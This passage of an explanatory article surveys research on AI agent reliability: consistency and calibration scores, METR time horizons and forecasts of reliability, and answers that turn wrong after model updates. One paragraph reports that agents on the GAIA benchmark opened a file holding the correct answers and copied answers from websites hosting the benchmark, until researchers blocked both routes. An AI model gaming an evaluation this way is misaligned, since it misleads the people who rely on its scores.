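Consistency hardly depended on model size, and small models often matched or beat large ones. Two agents with accuracies of 28% and 44% both scored 0.76 for consistency, higher than GPT-5.5. The researchers think larger models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. That may be right, but failing a task every time also raises a weak model's consistency score. Most agents used similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is correct.

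Newer agents broke rules far less often. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in 5%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newer agents' violations were not much milder. On a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high, average severity was 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2's figure comes from only about four runs.

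### Rephrased requests and failing tools

To test whether wording matters, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task the way a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often does no harm. On the open web, which GAIA tasks use, the same misreading can lead an agent to run a different search, and later steps build on the mistake.

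The rewrites weren't always equivalent to the originals. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. The score also compares only average accuracy before and after rewording, so an agent that fails the same number of tasks gets a perfect score even if they are different tasks.

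Nearly all the agents did well when tools failed, but this part of the test was mild. The test software picks 20% of tool calls to fail. According to the code outline in the paper's appendix, it then makes up to three recovery attempts, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success, before the agent sees an error. The chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so the agent sees an error in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

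### Whether agents can tell when they will fail

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets about 80% of tasks right when its stated confidence is 80%. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

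An agent can have one of these without the other. If it reports 70% confidence on every task and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to send to staff.

Calibration improved a great deal in recent models, and the researchers suggest that developers may have trained for it. But some of the improvement probably comes from higher accuracy alone. On the airline tasks, Claude 3 Haiku's calibration score was 0.329 and GPT-5.2's was 0.728. The paper's charts show nearly all agents as overconfident on these tasks. If these two were overconfident at every level of confidence, we can add the gap between confidence and accuracy to each model's accuracy to get its average reported confidence. That average is about 88% for Claude 3 Haiku and 87% for GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 was right three times as often.

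Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because at least Anthropic's models seem to report confidence differently from earlier models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5's confidence matched its results well, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident.

Discrimination, a model's ability to tell its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench, but from a low base. GPT-5.2 scored 0.567. For most models, keeping only the airline tasks they were most confident about raised accuracy no more than keeping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some discrimination, but it didn't improve in newer models and got worse in some. The most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80.0%, had an average discrimination score of only 0.54, so an airline using it could expect fewer failures but almost no warning of which cases would fail.

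### How far the Princeton result holds

Two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and one of these has only 26 tasks. An agent's scores can also differ a lot between them. GPT-5.5, for example, has a consistency of 0.84 on one and 0.61 on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

The researchers ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. Their experience elsewhere suggests the choice of scaffold could matter. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, which covers a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better with a scaffold built on Anthropic's Claude Code than with the group's own, though corrections to the grading accounted for part of the difference. A better scaffold might also make agents more consistent, for instance by checking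 each step, but the researchers didn't test this.

The overall score depends on how its parts are weighted. Almost all of the rise from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 came from predictability, which went from 0.43 to 0.82. Robustness contributed very little and consistency nothing. GPT-5.5 is therefore almost twice as good for someone who cares only about whether an agent's confidence can be trusted, but no better for someone who needs only repeatable results. GPT-5.5 is less consistent than the other leading agents, but predictability also accounts for most of their lead over Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers did choose their measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't have picked the ones that showed slow progress.

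They also had to correct the consistency calculation after four readers independently noticed a mistake. In the original version, any task with mixed results scored zero, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded three times. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the earlier draft, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. The tracker's averages now run from 0.55 to 0.87, though they also cover newer models. The corrected formula measures consistency only in the runs that took place, and with so few runs it overstates the agent's underlying consistency. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score 0, but it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three.

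In the same revision, the researchers found that agents on GAIA could open a file containing the correct answers, and that many had looked up the answers on websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers blocked both routes and say the general trend held after all these changes and with the newer models included.

A more basic objection is that separate measures of reliability are unnecessary, since a model that is always right is also consistent and can safely report full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it and that researchers keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones. As long as agents make errors, two with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to their users.

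At the best agent's accuracy of 80%, the range of possible pass^5 scores is still wide, which supports the reply for now. If accuracy reached 99%, measuring consistency separately would add little, at least over five runs. Even then, the researchers think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before its unpredictability stopped mattering. The calibration figures also give the objection some support, since part of the improvement in calibration seems to have come with higher accuracy.

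### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how the balance between consistent and chance failures changes as models grow. They split a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

They call the random part's share of the total error "error-incoherence". On a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, the error of 1 − p splits into a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a random part, p(1 − p). The systematic part is the chance that two separate runs both fail, and the random part is the chance that the first fails and the second succeeds. Error-incoherence is therefore the chance that trying again would fix a failure. It is zero for the steady agent and 80% for the erratic one.

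Hägele and colleagues used a version of this formula for SWE-bench, where each software test either passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on the probability a model gives to each answer, and usually took 30 samples per question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge. As the models grew, the random share of their remaining errors fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the researchers call this trend noisy.

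The random share of a model's errors can rise without the model making more random errors. If a small model never solves a hard problem, all its failures are systematic. A larger model that solves the problem one time in three fails less often, but trying again would fix a third of its failures. The researchers also assume that every answer key is correct, so a good model that disagrees with a wrong key on an easy question appears to make the same mistake every time.

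The same split works on the Princeton scores, because the random part of the error is a quarter of the gap between outcome consistency and 1. These are the results per 100 runs, averaged over GAIA and τ-bench:

| Agents | All failures | Systematic | Random | Chance that a second run fixes a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83 | 78 | 5 | 6% |
| Nine agents with 28% to 67% accuracy | 34–72 | 26–65 | 7–11 | 10–23% |
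| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 22 | 7 | 25% |
| Four agents with 75% to 80% accuracy | 20–25 | 16–21 | 3–5 | 15–23% |

The small number of runs makes the random part look somewhat smaller than it is, but the pattern is still fairly clear. Systematic failures fell by about three quarters between Claude 3 Haiku and the four most accurate agents. Random failures were more common in the middle group, whose agents could do more tasks but not every time, and in the best agents they were about as common as in Claude 3 Haiku. Nearly all the gain came from tasks that Claude 3 Haiku could hardly ever do. This would explain how accuracy can rise quickly while consistency barely changes.

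Hägele and colleagues found something similar in a simpler setting. They trained small models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to that point, but systematic error shrank much faster than random error as size increased. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to follow a long series of steps towards it.

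The length of a model's work affected the random share more consistently than the model's size did. In every setting the researchers tried, the random share was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs had a clearly higher random share, although their accuracy was about the same.

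Hägele and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. The evidence for this is weaker, because every task on which they measured systematic error had a clear right answer, and they believe the models had been trained towards the right goals. If a developer trained a model towards the wrong goal, its errors would be systematic, and the researchers worry that such errors would come to dominate as models improve.

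Random errors are easier to reduce than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same science question, the random part of the error was divided by the number of answers, so averaging four cut it to a quarter, while the systematic part didn't change. But averaging works only if the extra attempts do no harm. The airline could ask an agent five times how much a customer is owed and use the most common answer, but it couldn't have the agent issue the refund five times, because the customer would be paid each time.

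## Failure on long tasks and forecasts of higher reliability

An airline agent that rebooks a school group has to look up, change and confirm dozens of seats, and one wrong step can spoil the whole booking. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and nobody repairs mistakes, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right then completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time.

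Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find how many steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

number of steps ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

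Raising an agent's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets the agent do tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore seem to slow on a benchmark of short questions while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing. The last column is less encouraging, because an agent that may fail only once in 100 tasks can take on about one seventieth as many steps as one that may fail half the time.

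Error correction greatly changes this calculation. If an agent catches and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do harm, its failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) × (1 − c). An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its mistakes does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none. Repair is easy for a coding agent that can run tests and try again, but hard for an airline agent that has already issued a refund by mistake.

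A human reviewer can do the same job. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay arguing that AI will stay unreliable for a long time, cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 68% of agents in real use ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time, and a careful reviewer can fix the errors in the other runs before the next ten steps begin.

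### Models that repeat their own mistakes

The formula assumes that the error rate per step stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and in every turn they named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

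Accuracy may have fallen because the text the model had to read grew longer, or because that text contained the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with one in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as they added errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues think errors have this effect because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors makes another error more likely.

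Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, however, were about equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers in the record were wrong, even if all of them were. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting earlier turns also reduced the effect of earlier errors, but telling the models to check their own answers didn't fully remove it.

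Reasoning also let models take many more steps in one go. In a version of the test that required the right total at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, which is four nines. But each step was only a lookup and an addition, and agents doing office work have many more ways to go wrong. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites LOCA-Bench, in which agents work with growing amounts of office material, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models read). Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 96% of tasks with 8,000 tokens and on 14.7% with 256,000.

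### How METR measures the length of a task

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on each task, normally six times, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure difficulty, and an agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would.

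In the first version of this work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Critics often object to the 50% mark because a system that fails half the time is of little use for most unsupervised work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord, a researcher at Oxford, says METR chose that mark because it is the easiest level to estimate well. Ord wanted to know what the 50% horizon implies about higher success rates.

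His answer was a model with a single number in it. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human minutes, however far it has got. Its success rate on a task of length t is then:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the 50% horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. The formula has the same form as pⁿ, with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In this model, the 50% horizon also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/693 of it.

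Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Given the noise in the data, that was close enough to the 0.32 implied by Ord's formula. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. By Ord's formula, a model with that 50% horizon should fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's estimate was 20%. The formula therefore predicted less than a third of the estimated failures on short tasks, where models should become highly reliable first.

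### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a second number, k, to Ord's formula:

success = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, at around 0.6, and k had changed little as models improved. For humans, k was about 0.37. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k because of the gap between its two horizons, and was puzzled when its fitted k was much the same as other models'. He thinks there may be too little data on any one model to tell.

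This curve could arise because agents that survive the first few minutes have understood the task and are less likely to fail later. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve, as Ord had noted in his first paper. Suppose the failure rate is constant within each task, but half of the tasks at every length have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate is 36% on 8-hour tasks, so the rule of squaring predicts 13% on 16-hour tasks. The true figure is 25%, because nearly all the successes at 8 hours came from the easier kind.

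Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curve can't be used to distinguish these two explanations, however much data METR collects, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two successes in a row at a task are exactly as likely as one success at a similar task twice as long. The horizon for two successes should then be half the horizon for one. The two-success horizon should be less than half if the failure rate falls during a task, and more than half if the rate rises.

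Zhao estimates it at about 70% for a typical leading model in METR's newer data and 76% in the older data. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls, and in the older data the rate seemed to rise for all five leading models. The newer data are less clear. When Zhao kept only tasks for which METR had timed people, the result was no longer significant for any of the ten leading models. Zhao also notes that a task's difficulty for an AI may simply grow faster than the time it takes a person, which would look the same. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao credits AI assistants with much of the mathematics. It also depends on several assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data, such as that one run's result doesn't affect another's.

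METR's figures contradict one part of Ord's first model, the assumption that all tasks have the same failure rate per minute. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate per minute were the same for every task, it would have had the same result in all six runs on fewer than one task in ten. Many failures on long tasks are therefore repeatable failures on particular tasks.

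### Forecasting one failure in a thousand

Ord's constant-rate model is still useful for a first forecast, as long as its assumptions are clear. In March 2026, after correcting a mistake in its calculations, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, at about 12 hours. Ord's model then gives a failure rate of 1 − 2^(−1/12), or 5.6%, on a one-hour task. Reducing that to 0.1%, or three nines, would require a horizon of about 693 hours, roughly 17 working weeks. That is 58 times as long, or 5.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, this would take about 23 months, so a model released around January 2028 would reach it.

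The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last row takes the slope of METR's S-shaped curve from Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons.

| Assumption changed | Time until 0.1% failure on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 23 months |
| The starting horizon is 66 hours | 14 months |
| The starting horizon is 5.3 hours | 28 months |
| The horizon doubles every seven months | 41 months |
| Success follows a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 49 months |
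| Success follows METR's curve with Claude Opus 4.5's slope | 54 months |

The two starting horizons are the ends of METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra (2026) gives in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval is wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its limit was.

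The shape of the curve matters even more. In the last two rows, a model would need a 50% horizon of 27 or 67 working years before it failed only one in a thousand one-hour tasks. A model that could complete half of all decades-long projects would probably be more reliable than that on one-hour tasks, so neither curve is likely to hold so far from the data. Ord reports that the two curves fit the data about equally well but already differ twentyfold on the 99% horizon, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

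All six rows also assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve, that human time is a fair measure of difficulty, and that the tasks resemble METR's. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have risen together. That would support the assumed doubling time but not the starting point, because nobody has measured any current model's 99.9% horizon.

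METR can't yet measure it either. It says even a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, including very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure. Confirming a 0.1% failure rate would take about 3,000 error-free trials. METR's newer set has 228 tasks of all lengths, so a single faulty task would add about 0.4 percentage points to the measured failure rate. METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which weakens the long end of the curve.

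Most published forecasts avoid these difficulties by predicting the 50% horizon. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. In November, METR released new estimates on a set with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week here means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, Ord's model gives a 1.7% failure rate on one-hour tasks, and 99.9% reliability on those tasks would be about 15 months away at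 that doubling rate.

### Slower progress on real work

Companies' own records suggest a longer wait. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat these as 3-hour and 6-hour tasks, Ord's formula gives a 50% horizon of 1.4 to 2 hours in March and 2.7 to 4 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled in about seven and a half months, roughly half the speed of METR's recent trend and from a much lower starting point. At that pace, reaching 99.9% reliability on one-hour tasks would take about five more years. The estimate is crude, but the choice of formula can't explain such a large gap with METR's figure of a working week.

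Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. Agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for running models, so the average depends heavily on what researchers ask the agents to do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, says that estimates of the 80% horizon based on METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. It argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The comparison leaves out Anthropic, one of the leading developers, because it has not released comparable data.

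METR accepts much of this criticism. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences that METR has acknowledged, including that few of its tasks penalize mistakes. An agent in such a test can often try again, so its success rate may overstate how well it would handle real customers' money.

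The newest METR results are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer can mark, but training is much harder when a good answer is a matter of judgment.

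Progress could also speed up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly because its models were helping with the research. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, applies to work that is easy to measure, and rests partly on evidence that Anthropic removed from the public report. If the estimate is right, a forecast with a fixed doubling time could underestimate progress on such work.

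### How many nines are enough

Rabanser and colleagues think unsupervised, high-stakes work requires three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. A linear trend fitted to their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect each additional nine to be as hard to achieve as the last.

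This is similar to Ord's model. For a task of fixed length, each additional nine of reliability requires a horizon ten times as long. That is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At that rate, AI systems would reach five nines on one-hour tasks about 50 months after February 2026, in spring 2030. If doubling takes seven months, each nine would take almost two years. The two sides can therefore agree that reliability improves by one nine at regular intervals but disagree about how long those intervals are, and about whether progress on benchmarks carries over to real work.

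How many nines a job needs also depends on how long the task is and who checks the result. An agent with three nines on one-hour tasks would get through a week of 40 such tasks without a failure about 96% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues would accept lower reliability from a coding assistant whose suggestions a programmer reviews than from an agent that runs an industrial plant. For the airline, two nines might be enough if staff approve each refund, but not if the agent pays customers directly.

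## Correct answers that a model update turns wrong

An airline that has worked out which refunds its agent can safely pay has done so for one model. If it installs a better model, the agent will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but it may also get some cases wrong that it used to get right. These are negative flips. A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right. If we count both as shares of all cases:

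new error rate = old error rate − positive flips + negative flips

Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85% because 10% of cases turn right and 5% turn wrong (negative flips). The error rate falls from 20% to 15%, but a third of the new model's errors are ones the old model didn't make. Accuracy figures alone can't show how many answers turned wrong, because the same five-point rise could come with no negative flips or with negative flips in as many as 15% of cases. The maximum occurs if the new model fails only on cases the old one solved. A tester has to run both models on the same cases to count the flips.

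Papers also divide the number of negative flips by different totals, which can make the same update look mild or severe. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 with its predecessor, Qwen2.5, on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. The old model got 1,245 right and the new one about 1,308. This small gain was the net result of 365 negative flips and about 428 positive ones.

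| Negative flips as a share of | Invented example | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 5% | 12% |
| Cases the old model got right | 6% | 29% |
| The new model's errors | 33% | 22% |

Sheng and Lu report negative flips, the correct answers that an update turns wrong, as a share of the old model's correct answers. This suits a user who wants to know how many of those answers will become wrong. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, report negative flips as a share of all cases and also as a share of the new model's errors. They add the second measure because the first can't exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare models with different accuracies. The rates below are shares of all cases unless otherwise noted.

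### How many answers flip

Researchers first studied negative flips in image recognition. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to language, using small models such as Google's BERT and the GLUE set of tasks. In one task, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. When a larger version of BERT replaced the standard one, accuracy on that task rose by 0.35 percentage points, but 2.8% of cases, eight times the gain, went from right to wrong.

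Xie and colleagues also trained the same model again on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. Across seven tasks, an average of 4.3% of cases went from correct to wrong, while average accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.1%.

Updates to larger models also turn some correct answers wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) compared successive open models after training each one for a particular task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, accuracy rose only from 72.7% with Meta's Llama 1 to 72.9% with Llama 2, but 10.3% of answers went from right to wrong and about 10.4% went from wrong to right. Fewer correct answers turned wrong when the new model was much better. Microsoft's Phi 1.5 scored 70% on the same test, up from Phi 1's 32%, and only 2.5% of answers turned wrong.

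Sheng and Lu made the most recent of these measurements, testing five updates within four families of open models. This table gives the lowest and highest rates across the five updates, as shares of the cases the old model got right.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate science | 29–47% |
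| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 3–24% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Short programs | 10–14% |

All of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and none used a separate reasoning phase. The leading commercial models are more accurate, so fewer of their answers can be negative flips.

Some of these flips probably reflect lucky guesses by the old model more than knowledge the new model lost. If two models guess independently on four-option questions, each will be right a quarter of the time, and the new model will miss three quarters of the questions the old one got right. The old models were close to guessing on GPQA, where they got only 28% to 33% of questions right. Sheng and Lu also found that flips on multiple-choice questions were concentrated where the old model had been unsure.

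Ordinary variation between runs can also look like flips. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each task will appear to have a 16% negative flip rate (0.8 × 0.2) if a tester runs the same version twice. Sheng and Lu avoid this by having each model always choose its most probable next word. For commercial models that vary from run to run, a tester also needs to rerun the old version and count only the flips in excess of those between the two old-version runs.

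### Why a better model breaks correct answers

A new random seed is enough to cause flips, so any newly trained model will probably have some. Many may be close calls, where a slight difference in training changes the answer. This explanation works better for multiple choice than for programming, where the old model's confidence was a poor predictor of which answers would flip.

New training data can also turn correct answers wrong. Cai and colleagues trained a model that turns spoken-style requests into commands, first on four fifths of their data and then on all of it. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but 3% of cases went from right to wrong. Some of those changes may have come from the randomness of a new training run. Training on new material can also make a model forget what it learned earlier.

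Developers also adjust a model's behavior after its main training, often using people's ratings of its answers. An adjustment meant to make answers safer or more pleasant can change answers to unrelated questions. Faults in the software that runs the model can also make answers worse, even though nobody has changed the model.

### Ways to reduce flips and what they cost

One remedy is distillation, which trains the new model partly to match the old model's answers. Xie and colleagues applied it only to training examples that the new model was currently getting wrong and the old one had got right. This cut negative flips by 31% when the new model was the same size as the old one, and by 36% when it was larger. On one task, however, it raised the negative flip rate from 3.6% to 4.3%.

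An ensemble is a group of models that answer the same question and vote. A vote among five new models of the same size as the old one cut flips by 56%, even though the ensemble didn't use the old model's answers. Voting evens out some of the randomness of training. But it cut flips by only 21% when the new models were larger, and it requires the developer to train and run five models instead of one.

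Echterhoff and colleagues used an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. They trained it to follow the old model wherever the adapted model predicted the wrong next word, and the new model elsewhere. For the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut negative flips on HellaSwag from 10.3% to 6.1% of cases and raised accuracy by almost seven points. Total errors fell by about a quarter, so part of the reduction in flips came from better accuracy.

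The adapter is less useful when the old model is weak. Phi 1 solved only 3% of the problems in GSM8K, and an adapter trained to stay compatible with it cut flips by 2% but lowered accuracy by three points. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases.

A developer can also keep the old model running. Cai and colleagues used the new model to generate several answers and the old model to choose among them. In their tests, this reduced flips more than distillation or an ensemble did, but both models have to run on every case.

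Sending only the riskiest cases back to the old model would take fewer resources, if the developer could identify them. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, such as a low-confidence answer from the new model or a large difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same answer, but none was best for every task and update.

On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip only 59% to 63% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 82% to 85% when the comparison was limited to questions the old model had got right, but an airline wouldn't know which questions those were. On programming tasks, comparing the two models helped more often, but not for every update.

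Sheng and Lu then used these comparisons to send the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model in three tests. This repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips, but the old model also failed some cases that the new one would have got right. Overall accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points. The 1.8-point gain was only about three programming problems out of 164. The researchers also chose the warning signs after seeing the results.

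### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known claim that an update made a model worse comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Articles such as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought this result to the wider public.

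All 500 numbers in that test were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor asked the models about 500 composite numbers instead. The March version nearly always called a number prime, and the June version nearly always called it composite. They concluded that neither version could tell primes from composites, and that the update had changed GPT-4's behavior but not its capability.

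Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test and still found a large drop, as the final version of the paper shows:

| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with formatting marks removed | 52% | 70% |
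| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.1% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The new prime-number result doesn't refute the objection, even though the March version got about 70% of the composites right, which seems too many for a model that nearly always answers "prime". Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so a model could get that share right by recognizing only those and calling everything else prime. This shortcut wouldn't have worked on Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which left out every number with a factor below 30.

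The prime-number results also show that a fall in the overall score can understate how many answers turned wrong. At least 476 of the 1,000 answers turned wrong, all of them about primes, and at least 147 turned right, all of them about composites, for a net fall of 33 points.

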